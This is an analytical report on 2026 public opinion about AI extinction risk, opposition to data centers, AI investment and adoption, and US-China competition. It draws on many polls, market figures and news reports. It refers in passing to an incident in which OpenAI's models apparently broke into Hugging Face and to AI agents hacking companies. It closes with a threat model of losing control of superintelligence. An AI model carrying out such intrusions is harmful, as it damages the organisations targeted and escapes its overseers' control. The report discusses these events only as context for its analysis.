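Other pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. Change Research, a firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most preferred stricter regulation even when the question included the possibility that it might give China the lead. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, about eight in ten favored a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara,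 2025).

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested how a reminder about China affected people's answers. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits weakened once people considered that China might become the world leader in AI, but those who wanted rapid development remained a minority. Groups that lean in opposite directions therefore agree on the main result, so a slanted question is a less likely explanation.

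The argument that the United States must stay ahead in AI works best on Trump's own voters. Irtafax reports that nearly half of them said the country must not fall behind others in AI, even if keeping the lead meant taking risks. The wish to beat China is weaker among adults in general. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she did not see why a rival's behavior should dictate her own country's.

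### How far the parties differ

A trend is reliable only if pollsters have asked the same question each time. The longest such series on extinction is YouGov's, which goes back to 2023. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

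Politico's poll found a smaller partisan gap than YouGov's, though not a negligible one. Among respondents grouped by their 2024 presidential vote, 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 11 points compared with YouGov's 17. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, remarked on how closely the two sides agreed. Exactly 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and nearly equal shares saw a moderate risk. But 26% of the left and 17% of the right chose the answer between those two, a significant risk.

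Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how the pollsters sorted people. YouGov compared liberals with conservatives, while Public First compared two groups of voters, both of which included moderates. The questions also differed. A conservative might agree that a moderate risk exists and still not worry about it, especially if he trusts the president's judgment on it.

| Question | Left | Right | Difference |
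|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 17% | 17% | None |
| The risk is at least moderate (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| AI development should pause (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
| Being the AI leader is important (Pew, by party) | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
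| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, by party) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

The parties differ less about whether the danger exists than about speed and leadership. The largest difference is on speed, between a big majority of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Even among Trump voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted development to continue (40%). The figures on leadership come from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

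Neither party has turned the issue to its advantage. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. People who had voted for neither main candidate, or had not voted, were the least decided. In Politico's poll, 22% of all adults did not know whether to pause, compared with 16% on the right and 13% on the left, so the share among everyone else must have been well above 22%.

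Shorter poll series give a mixed picture of the past year. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Quinnipiac's sample expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after the break-in and Coxon's warning, the figure was 53%. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March, but a three-point change between samples of this size could easily be chance.

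Comparing different pollsters can even produce a trend in the wrong direction. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a May poll for The Economist in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found 64% in September. The drop is more likely to reflect a difference in method than a fall in concern, since AI agents hacked several companies that summer.

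### Whether extinction comes first

People can be concerned about many things at once, so a poll question about AI alone cannot show whether AI would matter more to their vote than prices or health care. Even people who rank AI near the top may be thinking of something other than extinction.

The best comparison with other issues comes from a June 2026 Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalries between countries. That is high for a subject that few voters discussed a few years ago. But people could name more than one concern, so the share who put AI first may be much smaller. "AI development" covers job losses as well as loss of control over AI. The survey came before the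 summer's events, and asking about the next five years may favor AI over problems people face now.

People who worry about AI worry about jobs at least as much as survival. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks driving the interstate day and night. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to kill everyone, and said there was nothing he could do about it. Gallup (2026) found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

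In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about threats to jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble grasping exponential growth, and can't relate stories about extinction to their own lives.

That test dates from 2025, before the break-in and Coxon's thread, and its result might be different now. It is still compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival. People may accept that a danger is real and still feel, like Theusch, that they cannot do anything about it.

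Quinnipiac's question about misuse is the most direct comparison since Coxon's warning. In that poll, 52% were more afraid of people using AI to do harm, while 33%, still a large group, were more afraid of AI acting on its own. The wording may exaggerate the difference, because "AI being used by humans to do harm" covers fraud, surveillance, war and much else that people already see in the news, while fewer people will have a clear idea of an autonomous agent.

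### Trust in the companies

Americans have little confidence in the people building AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society.

Trust in the technology itself is also low. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 28% said not much while 36% said not at all. More people trusted it to make unbiased decisions, but 56% had little or no trust in it for that either.

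This distrust helps explain why safety standards are so popular, since people who doubt the companies have reason to want someone else to check them. They disagree on who that should be. Most of the Reuters/Ipsos sample wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards. But voters in Fox News's poll were divided over who should regulate AI, and Public Citizen notes that only one in ten of them chose the president. A proposal for independent standards avoids this disagreement by not naming a regulator, which may explain part of its 86% support.

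### Other countries

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The wording and dates were the same, so these are the fairest comparisons available. Irtafax reports that in each of the six countries, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 22% to 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk, almost the same share as in the United States (Loupia, 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*). Only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

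Americans differed mainly in how many answered "almost certainly". In the United States 17% did, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries and about 11% across the other five. But Americans were no more likely to support a pause. Support ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, with the United States in the middle at 48%. Political divisions over AI were also sharper in the United States than in Europe or Canada.

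Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports on a separate survey of nine countries, in which half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In all nine countries, men were more positive about AI than women were, possibly because women suffer most from deepfakes and from harassment that uses AI. People generally wanted rules rather than bans, much as Americans did in September when pollsters gave them the choice.

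All six countries in Politico's survey are rich Western democracies, and people elsewhere may see the risk differently. Gallup asked adults in 37 countries how they felt about AI in general, and in 34 of them more people felt positive than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). These results do not rule out a fear of extinction, since a person can enjoy using AI and still think it might kill everyone.

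## What has moved public opinion

Americans turned against data centers, and grew more pessimistic about AI in general, months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Critics of extinction warnings often conflate them with opposition to data centers. Nathan Leamer blames "doomers" for Americans not building data centers, and President Trump described a single conspiracy against AI and data centers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says "anti-data-center propaganda" has misled people so badly that they would rather have a coal plant nearby than a data center. But messages against data centers are different from warnings that AI could kill everyone, and either could have spread without the other.

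### When opinion turned

Three polling organizations have asked the same question about local data centers more than once. The table gives the share opposed.

| Series | 2025 | February to April 2026 | May to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, in the local area | 26% (March), 52% (December) | 65% (April) | No poll |
| Heatmap, near the respondent's home | 42% (fall) | 52% (February) | 71% (May), 75% (August) |
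| Annenberg, in the respondent's area | No poll | 49% (February and March) | 61% (June and July) |

The first row comes from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Heatmap, a news and data company that covers energy, published the February figure in the second row. The May figure is from Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, and the August figure is from NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The last row is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

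Only figures in the same row are comparable. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March, while Annenberg found about half that month. The difference is probably because many of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data center.

Lichtenberg dates the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, which may be a little late, since Change Research had already found a local majority opposed in December. Either way, opinion turned before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and well before Coxon's thread in September. Heatmap's figure rose 29 points between the fall and May, and only four more by August.

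Quinnipiac's broader question showed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI had already risen 11 points in the year to March 2026, and it barely changed between then and late September, about two weeks after Coxon's thread. The question may miss new fears of extinction, since someone who has just started to worry about 2030 might still expect AI to be useful until then. But if the alarm had turned people against AI as a whole, the figure should have risen.

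Extinction warnings issued before the September alarm may have affected public opinion, but the timing makes them an unlikely main cause of the shift. In March 2025, almost two years after the heads of three AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, voters still favored building data centers across the country by 65% to 14%, according to Change Research. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letter, the statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. People can absorb an idea without searching for it, but these figures show no sign that the warnings had alarmed the public.

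Many people accepted the warnings without acting on them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, before the break-in. Of all respondents, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, and about 2% did both. On these rounded figures, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

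### The reasons people give

A pollster who offers a list of reasons largely decides what answers people can give. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents of a local data center three reasons to choose from, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include AI itself.

Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 people that included AI among the answer choices. Asked what they would think about if a company proposed a data center, 59% chose energy or water prices and 50% chose environmental damage. Job losses from AI or automation came next at 44%, and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse. People who chose that last answer may have had extinction in mind, but they could equally have been thinking of deepfakes or loneliness.

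When opponents of data centers answer in their own words, they mention AI much less. In April, half of the opponents Gallup questioned mentioned the resources that data centers consume. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, including traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI. In June, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults an open-ended question, and the most common words among opponents were "water," "resources" and "environment." Republicans and Democrats used much the same words.

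Electricity bills may matter less to opinion of data centers than people say. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a Harvard study that asked 1,000 people in November 2025 what they expected from a nearby data center and whether they would support one. About two-thirds expected higher electricity prices, but concerns about the community's quality of life were twice as important as prices in explaining support. The public was still roughly neutral at the time. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, a little below car factories and well above petrochemical plants, according to Harvard's Salata Institute. Most of the turn against data centers came later, so the study cannot show what drove it.

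By March 2026, more people opposed a local data center (71%) than a local nuclear plant (53%), according to Gallup. Water use and noise alone can't easily explain the difference. The National Security Institute compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants in a randomized experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge data centers by what they think of the AI industry. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First reached a similar view after an August survey, telling the technology think tank ITIF (2026) that the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general."

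Two findings complicate the idea that dislike of AI drives opposition to data centers. Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as places that store and process data. Mentioning AI raised national opposition only from 51% to 55% and made almost no difference to opposition nearby, though this may be because most voters already know what the buildings are for. The second finding is harder to dismiss. Between the spring and July, local opposition in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys rose 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Dislike of AI may explain why people object to data centers more than to warehouses, but it does not explain why opposition kept rising in those months.

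### Experience and jobs

Few opponents of data centers can be speaking from experience of living near one. Fortune (2026) reports that 8% of Americans know there is one near their home, and another 15% think there might be.

Far more people have now used AI, and the heaviest users are the least worried about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other differences. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this does not prove that using it makes anyone more optimistic. But it is evidence against the idea that disappointing chatbots caused the backlash. Opposition to data centers hardly varied with use, at 64% among nonusers and 60% among heavy users.

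New Hampshire residents did not become less worried about AI as more of them used it at work. NHPR's *Concern about AI is growing among NH residents* (2026) reports that the share of the state's workers who use AI on the job rose from 44% to 59% between October 2025 and late May 2026. Over the same months, the share of residents who expected AI to hurt the country rose slightly, from 61% to 64%.

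Fear for jobs fits the timing better. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. That 14-point rise is larger than the rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good. People were mostly thinking of other people's jobs, since only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. This fear probably comes more from the news and conversation than from losing work.

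Some of that news came from the industry. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, notes in *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) that public fears mirror statements by some AI executives, such as Dario Amodei's prediction of an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. Critics who argue that AI companies talked the public into pessimism have a better case if they cite these forecasts about jobs rather than warnings of extinction, but nobody has shown that the forecasts changed public opinion.

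### A talk at Harvard

Polls taken months apart cannot isolate the effect of a warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines opinion more closely, through a survey of an audience at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

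Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Newcomers' estimates changed the most.

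| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, too few to show that the event made experts more skeptical. But the small number of changes is consistent with Field's experiment, in which people trained in machine learning hardly changed their opinions after reading a short warning.

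Kestin and Soares's result is good evidence that an hour of argument can shift an interested newcomer's views, but much weaker evidence about the public. The participants had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their median estimate was around 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The study had no comparison group. Some participants may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after hearing the speaker, even anonymously, and the second survey came straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

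### Testing one message against another

Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems because people are assigned messages at random. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. In a separate experiment on 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of the risk more than hopeful ones did, and most clearly increased support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation more than fearful ones did.

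Extinction ranks below some other harms from AI when researchers test what would make people act. Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to do something about them. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14.

The American test by Trippenbach and colleagues also ranked extinction last, but it measured how compelling people found messages relative to one another. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages from a set of 18 and chose the most and least compelling. A message can finish last in such a ranking and still persuade people. Extinction also ranked higher in one group, placing fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers want campaigners to talk about nearer harms, which is another reason to prefer the British trial.

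These results are compatible, since people can accept a warning and still see nothing they can do about it. They can more easily see how to act on a proposed data center, because it comes with a public hearing and a council vote.

No randomized test seems to have directly compared messages about extinction with messages about competition with China. The closest is the America's New Majority Project poll, in which a reminder about China weakened support for limits on AI but did not reverse it.

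### What the break-in added

A real incident may persuade people who are unmoved by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants rated a script continuously as they listened. In late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and they report a sizable effect. The warning had sounded like fearmongering but now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

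The contrast between the two rounds is only suggestive, because the researchers changed other parts of the script too. They admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and they replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules.

In August, a month after the break-in became public, most participants had never heard of it. By late September, most Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The public may therefore have learned of the break-in only because of the warning, which people might not have believed without the break-in.

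### How much the warnings caused

If that is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of the public's fear in September came from Coxon and how much from OpenAI's models. The break-in, the employees' letter and the resignation all came within eight weeks, and journalists covered them as one story. Coxon also cited the attack. Anyone who told a pollster in late September that AI might destroy humanity could have been responding to any of these events, or expressing a view formed years earlier.

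According to YouGov, worry that AI might end humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and hardly at all among conservatives, although both groups lived through the same events. Engagious found a similar split in how the two groups reacted to warnings from executives. Neither result shows why, but a warning's effect seems to depend heavily on whether the audience trusts the person giving it.

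Studies of how people talk about AI cannot yet establish what has moved public opinion. Anthis and colleagues found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was already one of the main disputes in newspapers, on Twitter and among AI professionals. Their texts end in 2024, so they show that the public could encounter the argument before the backlash, but not who took it up in 2026.

Separating the causes would require questioning the same people before and after each event and recording what they had heard. Annenberg's researchers appear to have interviewed some of the same people in successive surveys, which is closer to that method than what most pollsters do. Their last interviews took place three days after Hugging Face announced the attack and seven weeks before Coxon's thread.

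## Whether fear of AI has cost the United States investment, adoption or its lead

Extinction warnings were probably not the main reason Americans turned against data centers, so they deserve little of the blame for the projects opponents have stopped. But people who argue that fear hurts American competitiveness say it also keeps money out of AI, discourages people from using it and lets China catch up. Company accounts, satellite images and surveys offer some evidence on each claim, although the effects of a warning issued in September 2026 could take a year or more to show up in some of that evidence.

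### Investment

When Jensen Huang complained in January 2026 that pessimism was scaring people away from investing in AI, four of the biggest builders of data centers were planning to spend at least $640 billion that year on buildings and equipment. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had raised their plans to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent more than $210 billion from July through September, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies' late deliveries of computing capacity.

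Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nearly seven weeks of that quarter came after Jacob Coxon's thread, but customers had probably ordered many of the chips before it. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are a better guide to the demand it expects. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter, mostly through contracts for memory chips that run for several years. Nvidia is unlikely to have taken on that much if it thought warnings were about to cause a collapse in demand. It forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, according to TANTV's *Nvidia Reports $115.8 Billion Quarter and Guides to $130 Billion Next Quarter* (2026).

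These figures contradict the claim that warnings have reduced investment in AI. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but it is hard to see how it could have grown much faster when suppliers were already delivering late.

Huang's claim was also partly about investment that makes AI safer. The capital spending of four giant companies is very weak evidence about such investment, because they can pay for much of their spending out of profits, while a start-up working on AI safety has to persuade outside investors. Testing Huang's claim would require figures on what such start-ups raised before and after the warnings, and he has not offered any.

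### The fall in AI shares

The best evidence for Huang's view comes from September 14, the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and his rivals endorsed him. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) attributes a worldwide selloff in technology shares that day to these calls. Nvidia fell 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 5.3%. Investors were reacting to the prospect that AI companies would buy less equipment, which a slowdown might well cause. That is different from fearing extinction, which would threaten companies in every industry equally.

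The drop did not last. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6. A much bigger fall began at the end of that month.

| Date | Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | Reasons in news reports |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | 0.6% | AI executives' calls for a slowdown |
| October 30 | More than 3.5% | The cost of AI and doubts that it will pay off |
| November 5 | 5.5% | The Democrats' midterm victory, building delays, financing and doubtful returns |

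The figures for October 30 come from Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), a summary of a BBC report, and the size of the November fall comes from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). In October, investors worried that companies were spending too much on AI, which is nearly the opposite of Huang's complaint. According to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), demand for AI was strong at the time, but the spending was enormous.

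Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, connects the fall in tech stocks on November 5 to the votes against data centers two days earlier. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall partly to investors' fear that the Democrats' victory would stall construction, but also to a rise in interest rates in late summer, which hurt smaller companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI computing. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, had lost at least half their value since October 6, and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record.

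One fund manager told Reuters to expect "a lot of pushback" from people who did not want a data center straining their local power and water supplies. None of the analysts Reuters quotes mentions extinction. The warnings could still have contributed indirectly by helping to elect politicians who want to slow construction, but the market had begun to fall before anyone knew the election results. The decline also lasted longer than September's. On December 4 the Nasdaq was at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026), about 8% below its close on the day investors reacted to Amodei.

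### Data centers: blocked, delayed and built

Local opposition to data centers has a measurable cost, but the usual figures combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks the opposition, separated the two in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. It counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones over two years, so only 28% of the total was blocked.

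Later counts are much larger. Fortune (2026) gives the group's total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first three months of this year. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the spring figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarizes a count for the summer by Relae, a climate company.

| Period | Projects | Value | What the count includes |
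|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Relae counts only cancellations, so the last row does not show a fall in opposition. It counted 16, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae attributes all 16 to community opposition. According to McLaren, local governments formally refused seven of them, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

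Opponents blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, assuming no project was counted in both quarters. That is more than 25% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year, but the comparison exaggerates the damage. The money for each project would be spent over several years of building and equipping, most of these projects were probably only delayed, and a developer who loses one site can look for another.

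A fairer comparison sets the value of the disrupted projects against the value of those that went ahead. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images of more than a thousand American data centers to estimate that developers started work this year on sites that will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. That is five times the value of the projects opponents had blocked or delayed by the end of June. If blocked projects still make up about 28% of that disrupted value, the new sites are worth closer to eighteen times as much as the blocked ones, though Relae's summer figure suggests that cancellations have since become more common.

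Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July through September, 28% less than the record they set in the spring. (New York City uses about 10 gigawatts at its peak.) It was still the third-biggest quarter in Cleanview's data, and October was the second-biggest month. Three buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total. If developers had started them a month earlier, the summer decline would have been 14%. Because the decline depends so much on when three buildings were started, it is too weak to show that Coxon or anyone else slowed construction.

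Opposition is also only one cause of delay. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described a forecast that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Opposition does not always stop construction, either. Fortune reports that work on a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after people there voted against it.

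Voters were even less welcoming on November 3rd. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. These places were not representative of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. The column attributes the anger to the usual local complaints and to secretive deals with local officials.

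Nathan Leamer and President Trump are therefore right that opposition is stopping American data centers. They have much less evidence that fear of extinction is causing it. The timing also weakens that claim, because the value of the projects that Data Center Watch counts as disrupted peaked in the first quarter and fell by nearly half in the second, before the Hugging Face break-in and before most Americans had heard of Coxon.

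### Use and trust

Huang thinks adoption matters most. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*, he said in an interview that "the only way we get left behind is if we don't apply the technology."

Americans trust AI less than Chinese people do. Besides the Stanford figures that David Sacks cited at Davos, a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. If trust determined use, AI use should be far higher in China than in the United States.

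The United States does not appear to be behind in adopting AI. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. China's official internet survey put the figure at about 37% of the population in June 2025, and the European Union's statistics office found that a third of Europeans aged 16 to 74 had used it in 2025. The surveys cover different age ranges, and the American one leaves out the oldest people, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

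Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, based partly on data from its own products, were less favorable to the United States. They showed that 28% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 44% in France and 16% in China, though Microsoft may have poor data on Chinese apps. The two sets of figures differ on whether Americans use AI more than Europeans, but in both, Americans use it more than the Chinese.

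AI use has also kept growing during the backlash, as it did among New Hampshire's workers. Nvidia's sales to industrial firms and other customers outside the largest cloud companies nearly tripled in the year to October.

Fear may still keep some people away from AI. A hospital or school district, for instance, might put off buying it because staff or parents object. But nobody seems to have measured how many such decisions the extinction warnings affected, and there are no comparable national figures yet from after September. The available surveys contradict the idea that Americans' distrust has left them behind China in using AI, but no one has tested whether Americans would use it more if they had heard fewer warnings.

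### The lead over China

China has not caught up either. After Coxon resigned, ChinaTalk estimated that the United States led by nine months, but it based this on a comparison of models that developers had been working on long before he left. If the warnings have slowed American laboratories, the effect would show up in models released in 2027.

Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks because of its own safety concerns. If every American company did the same and Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the delay would use up about 15% of a nine-month American lead. That would be a real loss, but Anthropic's main American competitors have not matched the delay, and one company falling six weeks behind does not necessarily reduce the country's lead.

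Blocked data centers could matter more, since a country with less computing power can train fewer large models. Leamer fears that China will build whatever Americans refuse to. In *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), the consultancy ABI Research instead expects projects to move to remote American sites that generate their own power, to federal land, and to friendly places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. Washington would find a data center in the Gulf harder to protect, and the United States would lose some of the jobs and tax revenue, but an American company could still train its models there.

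### China's answer

China's government and state press attacked the September warnings and Amodei's plan, which gives some support to Scott Bessent's claim that the Chinese will not pause. But Amodei had asked China to negotiate a speed limit while also asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply, so China's reaction to him is weak evidence of how it would respond to a different offer.

Chinese officials have also warned about AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that uncontrolled competition between countries could turn AI into a "gray rhino," an obvious but neglected danger. A safety framework published with official backing that September covers the possibility that people will lose control of advanced systems. Chinese companies have continued to build powerful models despite these warnings, as American companies have despite warnings from their own executives.

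The two governments have talked more as the alarm has grown. Trump mentioned possible guardrails at the May meeting in Beijing, and a summit in September led to a formal dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

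Bessent added the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) points out that neither side's written statements included this. Nothing the governments have announced limits how fast anyone may develop AI. China has shown that it will discuss the danger, but its willingness to slow down is untested because nobody has offered it a mutual slowdown it could verify.

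### The danger in the race itself

The competitiveness argument is about what a country might lose by holding back on AI, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, worries about the risks of moving too fast. He wrote the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta. They oppose an American crash program to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb.

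They argue that China would have a strong reason to stop such a program before it finished. If the program succeeded, the United States could dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of what they had built, China would suffer along with everyone else. China could stop the program without winning the race, by stealing the model, hacking the computers to ruin the training, or, as a last resort, bombing the data centers. The United States would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese program.

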